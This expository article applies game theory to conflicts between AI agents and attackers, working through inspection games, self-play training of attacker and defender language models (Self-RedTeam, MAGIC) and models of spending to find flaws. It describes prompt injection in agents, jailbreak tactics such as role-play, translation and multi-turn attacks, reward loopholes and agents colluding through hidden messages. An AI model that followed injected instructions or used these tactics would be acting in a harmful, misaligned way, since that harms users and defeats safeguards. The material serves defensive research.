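# Game-theoretic models of conflict between AI agents and adversaries, and the equilibria they predict

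## Games, players and equilibrium

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. For example, whether a driver should speed, what price a firm should set and whether a state should cheat on an arms treaty all depend on the choices of others who are reasoning in the same way. The theory describes these situations as games and looks for outcomes in which no player has a reason to change their choice.

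Some of the players are now AI agents, which are software systems, usually built on a language model, that choose and carry out actions toward a goal. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2025) gives examples that range from booking travel and negotiating transactions to coordinating the response to a cyberattack. An adversary here is any person, firm or AI agent that gains from an outcome another player wants to prevent. Because AI agents read a great deal of text written by strangers, they are exposed to prompt injection, in which an adversary hides instructions in a web page, an email or a document, hoping that the agent will follow them. A hidden line might tell a shopping assistant to send its user's card number somewhere else. Where agents read one another's messages, the injected instruction can spread from agent to agent. The adversary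 writes its text with the likely defences in mind, and the defender picks defences with the likely text in mind, so each side's best choice depends on what the other does.

### What a game has to specify

A game-theoretic model of a conflict specifies the players, the actions available to each, what each knows when acting, the order in which they move, and how much each values every possible outcome. Zhu (2025) applies this framework to computer security in *Game Theory Meets LLM and Agentic AI*. The players are attackers, defenders and ordinary users, who can do harm through carelessness. An attacker can scan a network, exploit a flaw or copy out data, and a defender can patch, monitor, isolate machines or set up decoys. Information is often unequal, since an attacker may know of a flaw that the defender doesn't. The two sides may move simultaneously or in turn, and may meet once or many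 times.

A payoff is a single number for how much a player values an outcome. Payoffs are usually the hardest part of a model to specify. A company that wants its systems to be "secure", for example, must decide how many hours it would spend on checking to avoid one successful attack before its payoffs can be written down. A different number can change the behaviour the model predicts.

In game theory, a strategy is a player's full plan of action. *John von Neumann's Contribution to Modern Game Theory* (Forgó, 2004) gives the example of chess, where a strategy for White is a set of instructions covering every position in which White might have to move. That list would be too long for anyone to write out, but treating strategies as complete plans lets theorists reduce a long sequence of moves to one choice per player, made before play begins. Most of the mathematics starts from these single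 choices.

### Best responses and equilibria

A best response is a strategy that gives a player the highest payoff against the other players' strategies. In many conflicts, an opponent who expects any fixed choice can exploit it. A player can avoid this with a mixed strategy, which chooses among plans at random with set probabilities.

Mixing first proved useful in zero-sum games, where one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. Forgó's example is a penalty kick, with invented but plausible scoring rates. The kicker aims left, middle or right, and the keeper commits to a direction before seeing the ball. A kicker who always aims in the same direction can guarantee an average of only 5 goals in 10 attempts, while a keeper who always picks the same direction can guarantee only that the average won't exceed 8. If the kicker instead chooses at random, going left and right about 42% of the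 time each and down the middle about 17%, the average is 7.2 goals in 10 whatever the keeper does. A keeper who mixes in the same proportions can hold any kicker to that average. In *Zur Theorie der Gesellschaftsspiele* ("On the theory of parlour games", 1928), John von Neumann proved that mixing can make the two players' guarantees equal in this way in any two-player zero-sum game with finitely many plans.

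Most conflicts are not zero-sum. A defender who pays for an unnecessary inspection loses money that no attacker gains. John Nash's *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games* (1950) introduced the concept that covers these cases, now called a Nash equilibrium. It is a list of strategies, one per player, in which each strategy is a best response to the others, so no player gains by changing strategy alone. *Non-Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1951) then proved that every game with finitely many players and plans has at least one equilibrium, provided that players may mix plans. The proof uses a rule that adjusts any list of strategies by shifting weight toward the plans that would do better than the player's current mixture. A theorem about continuous functions guarantees that the rule leaves some list unchanged. That list is an equilibrium because no plan does better than the player's current mixture.

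The same paper shows that a player who mixes at equilibrium puts weight only on plans that earn the highest available payoff, because it would drop any plan that earned less. The opponent's behaviour must therefore make the player indifferent among those plans. This condition makes equilibria easy to compute in small games.

Nash's definition gives no player the advantage of moving first. The economist Heinrich von Stackelberg had already studied a market in which one firm moves first, in a 1934 German book translated into English as *Market Structure and Equilibrium* (2011). In a Stackelberg equilibrium, one player, the leader, commits to the strategy that serves it best given how the other will respond, and the other observes that strategy and plays its best response. In security models the leader is typically the defender, whose precautions an attacker can study before acting.

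### An inspection game

The inspection game is the standard small model of enforcement. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) traces its theory to arms control in the 1960s and describes later uses in auditing and environmental surveillance. The model also suits AI agents. Suppose that in each round a defender decides whether to inspect an agent's next action, while an attacker decides whether to plant an injection, and neither sees the other's choice. Inspecting always stops an attack but lowers the defender's payoff by 1, while a missed attack lowers it by 10. The attacker gains 4 from a missed attack, loses 6 if caught, and gets 0 by staying away.

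| | Attack | No attack |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect | defender −1, attacker −6 | defender −1, attacker 0 |
| Do not inspect | defender −10, attacker +4 | defender 0, attacker 0 |

No pair of fixed choices is an equilibrium. If the defender always inspects, the attacker stays away, and inspecting then only lowers the defender's payoff by 1. If the defender stops inspecting, the attacker attacks, and the defender does better to inspect again. In equilibrium, both players therefore choose at random, each with the probabilities that make the other indifferent between its two options.

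Let q be the probability that the defender inspects. An attack earns 4(1 − q) − 6q = 4 − 10q on average, and staying away earns 0, so the attacker is indifferent when q = 0.4. Now let a be the probability of an attack. The defender loses 1 by inspecting, whether or not there is an attack, and loses 10a on average by not inspecting, so the defender is indifferent when a = 0.1. In the unique equilibrium, the defender inspects with probability 0.4 and the attacker attacks with probability 0.1. Over 1,000 rounds that means about 100 attacks, of which 40 fail and 60 succeed. The defender loses 400 to inspections and 600 to damage, and the attacker breaks even.

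Doubling the attacker's penalty from 6 to 12 changes the expected payoff from an attack to 4(1 − q) − 12q, or 4 − 16q. The attacker is now indifferent at q = 0.25, so the inspection rate falls from 0.4 to 0.25. The attack rate stays at 0.1 because it depends only on the cost of inspecting and the cost of a missed attack, which haven't changed. Of the same 100 attacks in 1,000 rounds, 75 now succeed, up from 60. The defender spends 250 on inspections and loses 750 to damage, so the total is still 1,000.

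The political scientist George Tsebelis made this result famous in *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis* (1989), using a game between the police and speeding drivers. He showed that a higher fine leaves the rate of speeding unchanged at equilibrium and lowers the rate of policing. In the same way, at the old inspection rate of 0.4, the doubled penalty gives an attack an average payoff of −2.4, so attackers hold back. Inspectors then find nothing and inspect less, until the rate falls to 0.25 and attacks are worth trying again. The intuition that a penalty must deter comes from treating the inspection rate as fixed, when it is chosen by an opponent who reacts. Tsebelis named this mistake the Robinson Crusoe fallacy, after a man who believed that he was alone on his island.

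The way to reduce attacks is therefore to change the defender's payoffs. Halving the cost of an inspection to 0.5 lowers the attack rate to 0.05 and leaves the inspection rate at 0.4. Tsebelis likewise concluded that, for regulators and for managers who monitor subordinates, stiffer penalties reduce the amount of monitoring, while misconduct falls when monitoring costs less.

The evidence that the result holds outside the model is weak. Tsebelis cited a 1978 review by Daniel Nagin for the US National Academy of Sciences, which found that research had not established whether penalties deter crime, but those studies could have missed a real effect. The result also depends on who receives the fine. *Inspection and crime prevention* (Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang, 2013) solves a version in which the inspector keeps it, and a higher fine then reduces violations because it makes inspecting more rewarding.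 If the defender in the example above collected the attacker's 6, the attack rate would be 1/16, or about 0.06, and a fine of 12 would lower it to 1/22, or about 0.045. Very large changes in the payoffs also matter. If an inspection cost more than the 10 it might save, the defender would never inspect and the attacker would always attack. Finally, the calculation assumes that the defender cannot make a binding promise. A defender who credibly committed to inspecting slightly more than 40% of the time would face no attacks.

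Critics of the model often focus on an odd feature of mixed equilibria. At equilibrium the attacker earns 0 whether or not it attacks, so it has no positive reason to attack exactly one time in ten. That rate matters only because any other would give the defender a reason to change its strategy. Tsebelis offers an interpretation in which no one randomizes. Many officers and drivers meet, each with slightly different payoffs that the others cannot see, and each makes a definite choice. As the differences in payoffs shrink, the overall frequencies of these choices approach those of the mixed equilibrium. This interpretation seems more natural for a population of attackers.

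### Equilibrium and steady state

In an equilibrium, no player has an incentive to deviate, given what the others are doing. The definition doesn't refer to time or to how the players arrived there. A steady state is a condition that persists once a process such as learning, imitation or the spread of a tactic has reached it. The two can coincide but often don't, and the inspection game shows how each can occur without the other.

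*Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (Ishikawa and Fontanari, 2025) contradicts Tsebelis's view that the equilibrium would survive much weaker assumptions about rationality, with players reaching the same frequencies by simply adopting whichever strategy was doing better. In the paper's model, citizens and inspectors sometimes copy a more successful peer. When both populations are infinitely large, the model's equations are a form of replicator dynamics, in which strategies with higher payoffs spread. Unless the populations start exactly at the equilibrium, the shares of offenders and active inspectors circle it forever without approaching it. When offences are rare, inspecting is not worthwhile, so inspectors stop. Offences then rise until inspecting becomes worthwhile again.

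In finite populations, chance fluctuations push the system off its circuit until one strategy has died out in each population. Imitation then stops because there is nobody different left to copy. The resulting steady state need not be an equilibrium. For example, if every citizen offends and every inspector inspects, each citizen is punished in every round and would gain by obeying the law, but no law-abiding citizen remains to imitate. Penalties regain some influence in this setting. In Ishikawa and Fontanari's simulations, crime tends to die out when penalties are high and also when they barely exceed the gain from the offence, and the risk of crime persisting is greatest in between. The claim that penalties do not affect the crime rate therefore holds at the equilibrium, but it need not hold for a process that never settles there.

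A steady state may be bad for everyone in it, as the example of universal offending and universal punishment shows, and so may an equilibrium. In the equilibrium of the inspection game, the defender loses 1 per round and the attacker gains nothing. With no attacks and no inspections, the defender would lose nothing and the attacker would be no worse off, but the attacker could then gain 4 by attacking. In an example from Nash's 1951 paper, which has the structure of the prisoner's dilemma, two players can each get 1, but each can get 10 at the other's expense, and the only equilibrium leaves both with −1.

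Real players may not reach an equilibrium, for several reasons. A game may have more than one equilibrium (another of Nash's examples has three), and the definition does not select among them. Players may not know each other's payoffs, or may find the calculation too difficult. Zhu considers the assumptions of full rationality, perfect knowledge and fixed payoffs increasingly hard to defend in cyber conflict. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues point to a modified concept, due to Joseph Halpern and Rafael Pass, that reduces players' payoffs according to the computing their strategies require. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues also worry about AI agents that collude through hidden messages. Nash assumed that players act without communicating, and his equilibrium rules out only profitable deviations by one player at a time, so two agents may gain by changing strategy together even when neither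 would gain by changing alone. In Forgó's view, the theory works out how rational players ought to act, and experiments are needed to find out what real players do.

### What an informal simulation leaves out

Experiments with AI agents are often less formal. A researcher gives several language models roles and instructions in ordinary prose, lets them interact, and reads the transcript. Such a run is an informal simulation if it has no fully specified payoffs and no equilibrium to compare the result with, however much code or computing it involves. Ishikawa and Fontanari's study is also a simulation, but it specifies every player's payoff in every case and exactly how players revise their choices, so a reader can tell which results come from the payoffs and which from the copying.

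Suppose two language models play attacker and defender, with the attacker attacking in half of the rounds and the defender inspecting in half. An observer can use the payoffs in the table to identify each player's mistake. The attacker loses an average of 1 per attack, so it should stop attacking. The defender loses an average of 5 when it skips an inspection and only 1 when it inspects, so against this attacker it should inspect every time. If the models had only the instructions "protect the system" and "try to get in", the observer could not draw either conclusion. The attacker's play could be reckless, or it could be sensible for an attacker that values success very highly. Prose instructions also usually leave open whether the attacker knows how often the defender inspects, whether either side expects to meet the other again, and which actions count as legal moves.

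That last gap is also the reason to run such simulations. A game includes only the actions its author thought to list, but agents that write free text and use software tools can take actions nobody listed. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues argue that agents that are individually safe can form an unsafe system when they interact, through behaviour that studying each agent alone would not predict. An informal run may reveal such behaviour, but someone still has to specify the payoffs to determine whether an adversary would benefit from repeating it.

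## Training an attacker model and a defender model against each other

Reinforcement learning trains a model to produce more of whatever earns a high score. Developers must define the scoring rule before training starts, so it provides the explicit payoffs that an informal simulation lacks. If one model scores by getting past another's safeguards and the other scores by resisting, the training run is a game whose equilibrium a theorist can work out.

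Safety training usually has two separate stages. Developers collect jailbreaks (prompts written to get a harmful answer out of a model that would normally refuse), then retrain the model on them. Defences that look strong against a fixed set of attacks often fail against attackers who adapt to them. In *SecPO* (2026), for example, adaptive prompt injections succeeded 94% of the time against one earlier defence.

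Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, train the attacker and the defender together. Their method, Self-RedTeam, uses one language model for both roles. Given the attacker's instructions, the model first rewrites a plain request, called a seed, to make it more deceptive. It then answers the rewritten prompt under the defender's instructions, without access to the attacker's reasoning. A separate classifier, WildGuard, labels the exchange, and the rewards for both roles update the shared model.

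### The game and its rewards

Call the attacker's strategy A, the defender's strategy D, the prompt x and the response y. A reward model gives each exchange a score r(x, y) between −1 and 1. The objective is

min_A max_D E[r(x, y)]

where E is the average over the prompts and responses that the two strategies produce. The defender tries to raise this average and the attacker tries to lower it, so the game is zero-sum. In the theoretical version, a harmful response scores −1, a refusal scores 0, and a response that is both safe and helpful can score more than 0.

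In the training version, the score depends on three yes-or-no labels: whether the prompt is harmful, whether the response is harmful, and whether the response is a refusal. The defender gains h for a harmless response and loses h for a harmful one. It also gains f for refusing a harmful prompt or answering a harmless one, and loses f for answering a harmful prompt or refusing a harmless one. The table shows the defender's total score in each case, and the attacker's score is the negative of that total.

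| | Refusal | Harmless answer | Harmful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompt | h + f | h − f | −h − f |
| Harmless prompt | h − f | h + f | −h + f |

Half of the 26,000 seeds are harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as a request for a program that reads public government files rather than deletes them. The attacker makes these requests look suspicious and does better if the defender refuses them. They are included because a defender that faced only harmful prompts could earn the maximum by refusing everything without reading it. Against an even mix, a defender that refuses everything averages h, while one that tells the two kinds apart averages h + f.

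Under the rewards in the table, the attacker may also gain by making the defender answer a harmful prompt with gibberish. The classifier will probably record the gibberish as a harmless answer that isn't a refusal, which lowers the defender's score from h + f to h − f. Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, object to zero-sum rewards for this reason. In their game, the attacker scores when the defender complies with a harmful request or deflects a harmless one, so gibberish no longer helps the attacker and the game is no longer zero-sum.

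Self-RedTeam covers only conversations. *AgentSafeEvo* (2026) extends the zero-sum game to agents that use tools. Its attacker writes the user's request, the tool descriptions and the material the agent encounters, which can include prompt injections. The attacker's reward is the negative of the defender's average reward.

### The safety theorem

Liu and colleagues prove by contradiction that at a Nash equilibrium of the theoretical game, the defender's response to every possible prompt scores at least 0, which in that game means the response is safe.

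1. Suppose that at equilibrium some prompt x₀ draws a harmful response, which scores −1.
2. An attacker that sent x₀ every time would bring the average score down to −1. The equilibrium attacker is already playing a best response, so it must do at least as well. The average score at equilibrium is therefore −1 or lower.
3. A defender that refused everything would score at least 0 against any attacker, including this one.
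4. The defender would then gain by changing strategy alone, which contradicts the definition of an equilibrium. So no such prompt exists.

Refusal acts as a floor here. Because the defender can always fall back on it, no prompt can push an equilibrium defender below 0.

The theorem assumes the reward model's judgements are correct. If the classifier mistakes a certain kind of harmful answer for a harmless one, the equilibrium defender may give that answer freely, and the attacker gets no reward for eliciting it. Liu and colleagues also trained a model against a different classifier, Qwen3Guard, and graded it with WildGuard. It did better on most measures than the version trained with WildGuard, so the gains are unlikely to be a quirk of one classifier, though both classifiers could make the same mistakes.

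A defender that refuses everything also meets the guarantee, although it is useless. In the theoretical game, such a defender can be part of an equilibrium. Suppose the attacker only sends requests for which refusal is the best response. The defender cannot improve on a payoff of 0 against those requests, and the attacker cannot improve on 0 by sending anything else, because every prompt gets a refusal. Real training can produce a model close to this. Latent adversarial training, one method that Liu and colleagues used for comparison, cut the success of HarmBench's jailbreaks against an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 26% to 2%. But the model then answered only 0.4% of the harmless questions in a test of excessive refusal, down from 92%.

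### How the training departs from the theorem's game

Self-RedTeam adds two rewards to those in the table. The attacker and defender each earn a bonus for setting out their reasoning in a prescribed format, and the attacker earns another for not changing whether a seed is harmful. With these bonuses, the game is no longer zero-sum, because both players gain when they both follow the format.

Liu and colleagues answer that the bonuses stand in for rules about which strategies the players may use. With these rules, the remaining payoff is zero-sum, and they argue that the theorem then applies unchanged. But one rule forbids the defender from refusing harmless requests, which rules out the all-refusing defender in step 3. Another requires the attacker to remain able to produce harmless prompts, which rules out the attacker in step 2 that sends x₀ forever. The proof can still work if it treats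 harmful and harmless seeds separately and replaces the all-refusing defender with one that refuses harmful prompts and answers the others safely. However, this new defender has to tell the two kinds of prompt apart, which is most of what makes the problem hard.

The training also penalises the model for drifting from its original behaviour and mixes in ordinary examples of good answers to preserve conversational quality, neither of which is part of the theorem's game. Sharing one model between the roles also departs from that game. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing strategy alone, but here any update to the attacker also changes the defender. The roles interfere with each other in practice. When the shared model was Llama 3.1 8B, the attacker refused to write roughly 25% of its attacks, apparently because the defender's caution carried over. For the Qwen models, the rate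 was about 0.1% or lower.

### Circling an equilibrium

The theorem describes an equilibrium but does not show that training reaches one. Matching pennies, a small zero-sum game, shows how training can fail to reach an equilibrium. Two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. At the only equilibrium, both players choose heads or tails with equal probability.

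In a red-teaming version, an attacker can disguise a request as role-play or translate it into another language, and the defender can guard against only one of these at a time. The attacker uses role-play with probability p, and the defender guards against it with probability q. Let a = 2p − 1 and d = 2q − 1, so that both are 0 at the equilibrium. If the defender scores 1 for guarding against the method the attacker uses and −1 otherwise, its average score is ad and the attacker's is −ad.

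Both players now learn by repeatedly taking a small step in the direction that raises their own score. With a step size of s, the attacker changes a by −sd and the defender changes d by sa. If the attacker leans toward role-play, the defender starts guarding against it, so the attacker moves to translation, the defender follows, and the attacker moves back. The squared distance from the equilibrium, a² + d², grows by a factor of 1 + s² at every step. With s = 0.1, the players circle the equilibrium about once every 63 steps, and their distance from it doubles about every 140 steps. *Agentic Markets* (2025) reports the same outward spiral for learners that start close to the equilibrium.

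With infinitely small steps, the spiral becomes a closed loop. Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017), in *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning*, proved a related result in this limit for a broad family of learning rules, including the replicator dynamics behind the circling populations of inspectors and offenders. In any zero-sum game with an equilibrium that mixes all the available actions, play under these rules almost always returns arbitrarily close to its starting point, infinitely often. The average of play over time does approach the equilibrium, but a developer releases one snapshot of the defender, and a snapshot from the wrong moment guards heavily against role-play and neglects translation.

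Some learning rules avoid this circling. In extra-gradient methods, each player takes a trial step, computes which direction would help from there, and uses that direction for its real move. According to *On the Geometry of Games and their Solvers* (2026), such methods converge in games with the structure of matching pennies. A penalty for straying from a fixed reference strategy also damps the circling if it is large enough relative to the step size, but it moves the point where the players settle toward the reference. Self-RedTeam uses this kind of penalty.

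It is harder to establish whether language models circle in this way. In Self-RedTeam's training, the defender's rate of harmless responses levelled off near 100%, which Liu and colleagues interpret as a sign that training approached the safe region. But a steady score against the current attacker is weak evidence of equilibrium, since a new attacker might do much better. The proper check is to freeze the defender and train a new attacker against it to estimate how exploitable the defender's strategy is. *No Convergence in Learned Eavesdropping-Detection Dynamics for BB84 Quantum Key Distribution* (2026) applied this check in another field, the secure exchange of encryption keys, to attackers and defenders trained in turn, and found no convergence.

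### What Self-RedTeam achieved

Liu and colleagues trained five models: Qwen2.5 with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion, and a version of that Llama model with its tendency to refuse removed. They tested these on 14 benchmarks and report that attack success fell by up to 95%. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded on two of the tests. In the "Fixed attacks" baseline, only the defender learned, from a static set of prompts. Both this baseline and Self-RedTeam included the extra examples of good answers.

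| Model | Plain requests: original → Self-RedTeam | Jailbreaks: original | Jailbreaks: fixed attacks | Jailbreaks: Self-RedTeam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3B | 2.2 → 0.5 | 86.6 | 65.5 | 53.9 |
| Qwen 7B | 2.7 → 0.2 | 86.4 | 56.6 | 48.9 |
| Qwen 14B | 2.2 → 0.0 | 74.2 | 50.5 | 37.2 |
| Llama 8B | 6.3 → 0.3 | 67.5 | 25.9 | 21.4 |
| Llama 8B, refusals removed | 55.3 → 1.9 | 99.1 | 43.2 | 24.0 |

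The cuts of around 95% come from plain requests, which the four ordinary models already handled safely more than 90% of the time. On jailbreaks, across several benchmarks, the cuts for those four models range from 33% to 68%. Much of this improvement doesn't require a game, as the column for fixed attacks shows. Self-play improved on fixed attacks for every model on this test, but on HarmBench's jailbreaks the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and the ordinary Llama model did very slightly better with fixed attacks.

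These defenders are also not at the theorem's equilibrium. PAIR, an automated method that revises a prompt after seeing the target's replies, still succeeded on 11% to 19% of requests against the three Qwen models, down from a range of 22% to 31%. The theorem covers one prompt and one response, so it applies to PAIR's prompts. It does not apply to X-Teaming, a multi-turn attack that spreads a harmful request over several messages and succeeded on 62% to 80% of requests.

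The attacker trained in self-play produced attacks that were 17.8% more diverse in meaning than those of an attacker trained against a fixed defender. The latter used one tactic, wrapping the request in a detailed context, for 86% of its attacks, while no tactic accounted for more than 30% in self-play.

Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, found that attacks became less varied even when the defender kept learning. Three runs paired a 14-billion-parameter Qwen attacker with a separate, smaller defender. By the end, the attacker's attempts at the same request were 61% to 63% as varied as before training, while its success rate against the original defender had risen by 58 to 81 percentage points. Liu and colleagues instead compared attacks drawn from many different requests. By that measure, an attacker that reused one trick for each request could still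 look varied overall.

A weak defender may also explain the disagreement. *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) used a similar schedule, and its attacks late in training succeeded 57% to 65% of the time against a learning defender and 51% to 67% against a frozen one. If the defender's updates make so little difference, the attacker effectively faces a fixed opponent, and Liu and colleagues also saw attacks narrow against a fixed opponent.

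### MAGIC and the claim of safety for every response

The proof of the safety theorem assumes the defender always gives the same response to a given prompt, but language models usually sample from many possible responses. For a defender that samples, the same steps show only that the average score on each prompt is at least 0. *MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) points out that a defender can meet this average and still give some harmful responses, and it proposes a stronger guarantee.

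MAGIC trains two separate models and treats their interaction as sequential, with the defender seeing the attacker's prompt before responding. Self-RedTeam's defender also sees the prompt first, so MAGIC's novelty is its equilibrium concept. Wen and colleagues use subgame perfect equilibrium, which requires the defender to play a best response to every possible prompt, including prompts the attacker never sends. They prove that if a safe fallback scoring at least 0 exists for every prompt, then every response the defender might give in this equilibrium also scores at least 0.

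The proof considers one prompt at a time. A mixed best response assigns positive probability only to the options with the highest payoff, so the defender gives only top-scoring responses, which score at least as high as the fallback.

This guarantee adds to an ordinary Nash equilibrium only on prompts that the attacker never sends. On prompts that the attacker does send, harmful answers would lower the defender's score, so a Nash equilibrium already rules them out. For example, suppose that the attacker only sends requests that deserve refusal, so the average score is 0. The defender would answer some other prompt excellently half the time, scoring 1, and harmfully half the time, scoring −1. The attacker gains nothing by switching to that prompt, because its average score is also 0, and the defender loses nothing, because the prompt never arrives. This is therefore a Nash equilibrium, even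 though it allows harmful answers to that prompt.

Training provides no direct feedback on those prompts. MAGIC's defender learns from the prompts its attacker writes, and its good behaviour elsewhere depends on how well it generalises, which the theorem doesn't address. If the attacker narrows to a few tactics, more prompts go untested. The word "every" is also a problem, because under ordinary sampling a language model gives at least a tiny probability to any sequence of words, including harmful ones. It can therefore approach the equilibrium defender but never match it.

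The assumption about a safe fallback holds up better. MAGIC uses the same pattern of rewards as the first table in this section, with h = 1 and f = 0.5. Refusing earns 1.5 on a harmful prompt and 0.5 on a harmless one, so the fallback always scores above 0. Every answer the classifier labels harmful scores below 0. If f were larger than h, a harmful answer to a harmless prompt would score above 0 and count as safe. As in Self-RedTeam, these scores depend on the classifier's labels.

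Because computing the exact equilibrium is generally intractable, Wen and colleagues approximate it by updating one model while freezing the other and switching every 15 steps. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, MAGIC reduced the success rate of jailbreaks on one benchmark from 36.5% to 2.3%, while Self-RedTeam reduced it to 25.5%. But Qwen3Guard both supplied MAGIC's training rewards and graded this test, which favours MAGIC. With GPT-4o as the judge, PAIR succeeded 44% of the time against the original model, 32% against Self-RedTeam and 25% against MAGIC. Wen and colleagues also first trained their attacker on worked examples of 20 rewriting strategies, so the comparison can't show how much the sequential formulation contributed.

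Their attacker's success levelled off, which they interpret as a sign that the game reached an equilibrium. Other attackers did better against the same defender. AutoDAN-Turbo, which builds up a library of strategies as it goes, succeeded 55% of the time.

Their own comparisons suggest that the game mostly teaches the defender to tell jailbreaks from harmless prompts that resemble them. A defender trained without an attacker let through 12.7% of the jailbreaks in one benchmark, compared with 19.8% for the full method. But it complied with only 50% of harmless prompts written to look like jailbreaks, while the full method complied with 97%.

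## Deciding how much to spend on finding and repairing flaws

None of the models trained in self-play resisted every attack, so a developer that releases one still has to look for the remaining flaws and repair them. Past some point, more testing costs more than the attacks it prevents. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) studies whether repeated testing and repair can remove every flaw, and how much a defender should spend on this work when an attacker is looking for the same flaws.

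### Whether the repairs ever finish

Majumdar and Chavan begin with a list of possible attacks on an AI system. An attack may be a single prompt, a long conversation, or a prompt combined with particular documents and tools. In each round of testing, the defender discovers some of the attacks that still work. They assume that every working attack has at least a fixed chance ε of being discovered in the next round, that the defender repairs whatever it discovers, and that later updates never undo a repair.

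Under these assumptions, an attack survives t rounds with probability at most (1 − ε)^t. If the list contains N attacks, the probability that any of them survives is at most N(1 − ε)^t, which falls to zero as t grows. A defender facing a finite list of attacks therefore eventually repairs all of them with probability 1. With 1,000 attacks and a 1% chance of discovery per round, the defender can be 99% confident that none remain after about 1,150 rounds. Doubling the number of attacks adds only about 70 rounds, but halving the chance of discovery roughly doubles the number of rounds needed.

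Repairs go faster when one patch closes a whole family of similar attacks. Suppose each round of testing picks one of 100 attacks at random, including those already repaired. If each patch closes only one attack, repairing all 100 takes about 519 rounds on average. If the attacks fall into ten families of ten and each patch closes a whole family, the average drops to about 29.

An attack is also certain to come to light eventually if its chance of discovery shrinks over time, as long as it doesn't shrink too fast. Discovery is certain if the chances in successive rounds are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. If they are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the attack has a 50% chance of staying hidden forever. This matters for automated attackers like those in the last section, which narrowed to a few tactics during training and so tested others less and less.

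The list of attacks may not be finite. A model that accepts longer texts, for example, is open to attacks that would not have fitted before. For a list that grows without end, Majumdar and Chavan prove the weaker result that the defender eventually closes each attack, though some attack may remain open at every moment. Suppose the defender closes attacks 1, 2, 3 and so on in order, one per round. Attack 500 stays closed from round 500 onward, but after any number of rounds infinitely many attacks are still open, and any one of them is enough for an attacker.

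Even in ordinary software, repairs often fail to work or fail to reach users. The podcast episode *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* (Bressers, 2026) discusses security fixes that developers have made in a project's main code but not in the released versions that people run. Another episode, *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet* (Bressers, 2026), covers research on patches written by AI. A failure rate of one half would not overturn the theorem, as long as failed patches don't damage earlier repairs. Each round would have half the chance of closing an attack, so the wait would double.

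Repairs that don't last are a bigger problem. Majumdar and Chavan note that further training can weaken a model's earlier safety training. Suppose that in each round, testing has a 1% chance of finding each open attack, and each repaired attack has a 0.1% chance of reopening. The share of open attacks then settles at about 9%, and more rounds of testing at the same rate don't lower it. Majumdar and Chavan propose keeping a growing collection of known attacks that every update must block, along with harmless prompts that it must let through. They built a small version in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, but its guarantee covers only the prompts in the collection.

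### The race to find a flaw

The coverage theorems don't model what an attacker does while a flaw is open, so Majumdar and Chavan add a Stackelberg game about a single flaw. The defender moves first and pays for a discovery rate m, at which it finds and removes the flaw before anyone exploits it, and a repair rate μ, at which it closes the flaw after an attacker has got in. A rate of 2 means an average wait of half a unit of time.

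The attacker observes both rates and then chooses a search effort a, paying c per unit of effort upfront. Its search succeeds at the rate ra, where r is its productivity. All the waiting times are exponential, which means that the chance of success in the next moment is the same however long the wait has already lasted. Each side's chance of winning the race is then its share of the combined search rate, so the attacker wins with probability ra/(ra + m). A winning attacker gains v per unit of time until the repair, which takes 1/μ on average. Its expected payoff is

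U(a) = (v/μ) · ra/(ra + m) − ca

Each extra unit of effort adds less to the chance of winning than the one before. The attacker should therefore add effort until the last unit earns exactly what it costs:

vrm / (μ(ra + m)²) = c

Writing θ for vr/c, this gives ra + m = √(θm/μ), so the best response is

a = (√(θm/μ) − m) / r

whenever that is positive, and zero otherwise. It is zero exactly when mμ ≥ θ, which is the condition for deterrence. When mμ is below θ, the attacker wins with probability 1 − √(mμ/θ).

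Majumdar and Chavan set m, μ, r and c to 1 and v to 4, so mμ is 1, below θ, which is 4. The attacker searches with effort 1 and wins half the time. It gains 2 on average and spends 1, so its expected profit is 1. The defender loses 8 per unit of compromise time, so its expected loss is 4. The defender could deter the attacker by raising either m or μ to 4, or both to 2. Faster repair deters the attacker because it leaves less time to profit from a successful attack.

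A stronger defence can make the attacker work harder to keep up. With these numbers, as m rises from 0.25 to 1, the attacker's effort rises from 0.75 to 1, even though its chance of winning falls from 75% to 50%. Over this range, a defender that judged its spending by the amount of attempted intrusion would conclude that the money was making things worse. The attacker's effort then falls, reaching zero when m is 4. Ebel and Mitra (2023), in *Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity and their Optimal Investment Decisions*, found the same rise and fall in an earlier model without a discovery race, where the attacker makes repeated independent attempts to break in. They call the spending at which the attacker gives up the "Price of Deterrence".

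### When deterrence costs too much

Whether a defender should spend that much depends on the cost of discovery. Here the repair rate is fixed at 1, and each unit of discovery beyond the baseline rate of 1 costs κ. If the attacker responds optimally, the defender's expected loss is 8 − 4√m until m reaches 4, where the attacker is deterred and the loss is zero. An extra unit of discovery therefore saves the defender 2/√m, which falls from 2 at the baseline to 1 as m approaches 4.

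If κ is 2 or more, even the first unit costs at least as much as it saves, so the defender buys nothing. If κ is 1 or less, the defender buys every unit up to m = 4, which deters the attacker completely. If κ is between 1 and 2, the defender buys discovery until the saving from another unit falls to κ, at m = 4/κ².

| Cost per unit of discovery (κ) | Best discovery rate | Spending | Chance of compromise | Expected loss | Total cost | Total cost of full deterrence |
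|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 1.5 | 0% | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 0% | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 1.2 | 2.78 | 2.13 | 17% | 1.33 | 3.47 | 3.6 |
| 1.5 | 1.78 | 1.17 | 33% | 2.67 | 3.83 | 4.5 |
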